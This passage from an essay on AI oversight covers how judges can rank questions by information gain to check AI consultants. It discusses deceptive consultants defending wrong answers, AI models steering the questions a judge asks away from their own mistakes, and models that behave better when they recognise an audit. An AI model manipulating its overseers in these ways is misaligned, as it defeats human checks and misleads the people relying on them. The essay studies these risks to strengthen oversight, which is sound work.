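Here ε is the chance that the partner gives the wrong reply, which the researchers set at 10%, and H is the entropy of a yes-or-no reply with the probability in brackets. The first term is the captain's uncertainty about what the partner will say. The second is the part of that uncertainty that comes from the partner's mistakes and has nothing to do with the ships. A question with a 50% chance of a true "yes" gets the highest possible score, 0.53 bits, while one with a 10% chance gets 0.21 bits.

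The researchers compared models with 42 people who played in pairs. The targeting score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when captains hit the ships with fewer wasted shots.

| Captain | Bits per question | Questions with no information | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | 2.8% | 0.62 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.24 | 18.5% | 0.37 |
| Llama-4-Scout with ranking | 0.47 | 0.2% | 0.39 |
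| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.2% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 with ranking | 0.50 | 0% | 0.70 |

Ranking improved the questions of Llama-4-Scout, a small model, from worse than people's to as good as GPT-5's. But the model played hardly any better, because it still chose its shots badly. When the software also used its sample of boards to choose the shots, the model's targeting score rose to 0.74. Similarly, a judge with excellent questions might need help working out what the replies imply. These models date from 2025, and current ones may gain less from ranking.

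An overseer has no set of boards to sample from. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) had a language model supply the hypotheses in games of twenty questions. To identify a celebrity, for example, the model lists possible people and drops any who don't fit the earlier replies. It then proposes questions and estimates how likely each reply would be for each person on the list. A question scores well if its reply is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if the celebrity were known.

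In their illustration, "Is this person European?" scores 0.80 bits, while a question about whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal scores 0.01. The model can't predict the answer to either question, but it still couldn't predict the answer to the second if it knew the person's name.

GPT-4o identified 86 of 100 celebrities with this method, compared with 45 when it asked whatever question it thought best and 50 when it was given candidate questions and chose the one it judged most informative. Most of the benefit therefore came from calculating the scores, which is a reason to be wary of priority labels like GPT-4's.

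The calculation takes many calls to the model for every question. Mazzaccara and colleagues avoided this by using scores in training. They trained a small model on 55,000 pairs of questions to prefer the question in each pair that split the remaining candidates evenly over the one that did not. On one set of new games, the share of games it won at the first attempt rose from 57% to 69%.

### When the simulated answerer is too honest

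All of these rankings depend on the software's assumptions about how the answerer will behave. In the Battleship study, the partner made random mistakes at the same rate for every question and every true board. Human partners behaved in less simple ways. One said that a ship was vertical when it wasn't, and the false reply led the captain to hit a different ship. After a run of misses, another captain began the next question with "you lied".

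*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* suggests estimating each partner's error rate during play instead of fixing it in advance. That would help a captain decide whether asking is worthwhile, but it wouldn't change which question ranks first, because the formula always scores a question higher when the chance that its true answer is "yes" is closer to 50%, whether the error rate is 1% or 40%. To rank questions for a dishonest answerer, the software has to simulate how that answerer would reply if each hypothesis were true.

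A deceptive answerer is easy to simulate in logic puzzles, where a guard may lie every time. *Two Agents, One Prompt, and Your Weight* (2025) shows that a questioner can get the truth even from possibly deceptive agents if they behave consistently and the questioner understands their logic. A consultant who lies only when it helps is much harder to simulate. Choudhury and colleagues found that their method still worked well with an answerer that differed from the simulated one, but that answerer was honest.

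### From a vague doubt to a ranked question

Suppose a consultant says that Varga switched off the beacon to save power for the infirmary pumps (answer B). The judge feels that the pumps are a convenient excuse but has no specific objection. The aid first prompts the judge for another explanation, and the judge says that Varga might have been hiding from the raider (answer A). The judge gives each answer a 50% probability.

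A model then proposes four questions. The judge's vague doubt leads most naturally to the first, a request for more evidence about the pumps. The last is a request for a verified quote of the 200 words just before Varga touches the switch, along with the quote's position in the story.

To score the questions, the model estimates how likely each reply is under A and under B. It puts the probability that the 200 words mention the raider at 0.7 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true. It puts the probability that further evidence about failing pumps exists at 0.85 under A and 0.95 under B. For the question about timing, it reuses the earlier likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.2. It assumes that an honest source would know why Varga acted.

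The model scores every question twice, once for an honest source and once for a consultant who, if A is true, answers 90% of the time as though B were true.

| Question | Honest source | Consultant defending B |
|---|---|---|
| Is there more evidence that the pumps were failing? | 0.02 bits | Almost 0 bits |
| Why did Varga switch off the beacon? | 1.00 bits | 0.05 bits |
| Did she know about the raider before she touched the switch? | 0.40 bits | 0.005 bits |
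| Please quote the 200 words before she touches the switch. | 0.30 bits | 0.30 bits |

If questions are ranked on the assumption that the consultant is honest, "Why did Varga switch off the beacon?" comes first. If they are ranked by simulating the consultant, the request for the quote comes first, because the consultant can't change the wording or choose the passage. The judge should raise the probability of A to 88% if the quote mentions the raider and lower it to 25% if it doesn't. If the consultant quotes a different passage, that is itself a reason to doubt B.

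The weak point is the source of the likelihoods. A model without access to the story can only guess that the passage would mention the raider 70% of the time under A. A model with access could estimate this better, but it would then have the same information as the consultant, and the judge would have to trust it not to favor a side.

### When the AI steers the questions

In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 wrote both the answer and the questions for checking it. There is no sign that it chose questions to protect its answers, but a model that misses its own mistake may not suggest questions that would reveal it. A model trained to win approval could also learn to suggest questions that don't expose its mistakes.

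A consultant defending B could suggest asking how many pumps had failed, how many patients depended on them and how long the repairs took. Even if it answered all three truthfully, the judge would become more confident in B without learning anything about the raider. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example gets convictions in a similar way, by choosing what to investigate.

Suppose one in five of the questions a judge might ask would expose a mistake. A list of six questions drawn at random has a 74% chance of including at least one of them. If the AI leaves them all off the list, the chance is zero, however well the judge chooses from it. The judge may also stop thinking of other questions, and so do worse than with no list.

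Several safeguards seem worth trying, though nobody appears to have tested them with people overseeing an AI. The judge could write a question before seeing the suggested ones, so that at least one question is free of the AI's influence. A different model could suggest the questions without knowing the first model's answer. This removes an obvious motive for steering the judge, but two models with similar training may overlook the same mistakes. In a debate, each side could suggest questions for the judge to ask the other, since each gains by exposing its opponent.

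The system could also add a request that the AI can't predict, such as a randomly chosen page of the story. Most random pages will be useless, so this would work better as an occasional check than as the judge's main source of evidence.

Developers could measure steering by giving the AI problems with known answers and counting how often its lists include a question that would expose a wrong answer. The expert ratings in Recchia and colleagues' experiment amount to a small audit of this kind. All 12 lists contained at least one useful question, which is fairly reassuring about GPT-4. Such an audit would be weaker evidence about a model that can recognise when it is being audited and suggest better questions during that time.

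### Rules for the judge to follow

A procedural rule avoids the risk of steering because the judge still writes the questions. For example, judges could write down, before asking a question, what reply they expect if each answer is true, and ask something else if the two expected replies are the same. In the Lojban problem, this would have eliminated the questions about phrases that appear in both options. It would also make it harder for judges to decide afterwards that a reply fits the answer they favour. Nobody seems to have tested this rule with judges of AI, and judges who don't know the subject may predict the replies badly.

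A second rule would require at least one question on behalf of each answer. People may need this rule most when they agree with the AI. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants were more likely to write a follow-up question when they disagreed with a model's answer than when they agreed. Someone who has accepted a wrong answer is therefore less likely to ask the question that would expose it.

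This rule is also only a proposal. The closest test is the smaller experiment by Recchia and colleagues, in which people who first read arguments for both answers seemed to do better when the model was wrong. Like looking for two rules, the proposal should help more in open conversation than in a debate. In a debate, one good question can test both answers, so requiring a second might waste a round.

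A third proposal, also untested, aims to keep judges from stopping too early by requiring a judge whose preferred answer changes to ask one more question before giving a verdict. A judge who has moved from 45% to 60% confidence in an answer still has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, so under Michael and colleagues' scoring rule, another round is worth its penalty if it removes about a twentieth of that uncertainty.

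The extra round could do harm when the judge has just switched to the right answer, because it gives a dishonest expert another chance to persuade the judge to switch back. Asking for a specific verified passage in that round, instead of further argument, would make that harder.
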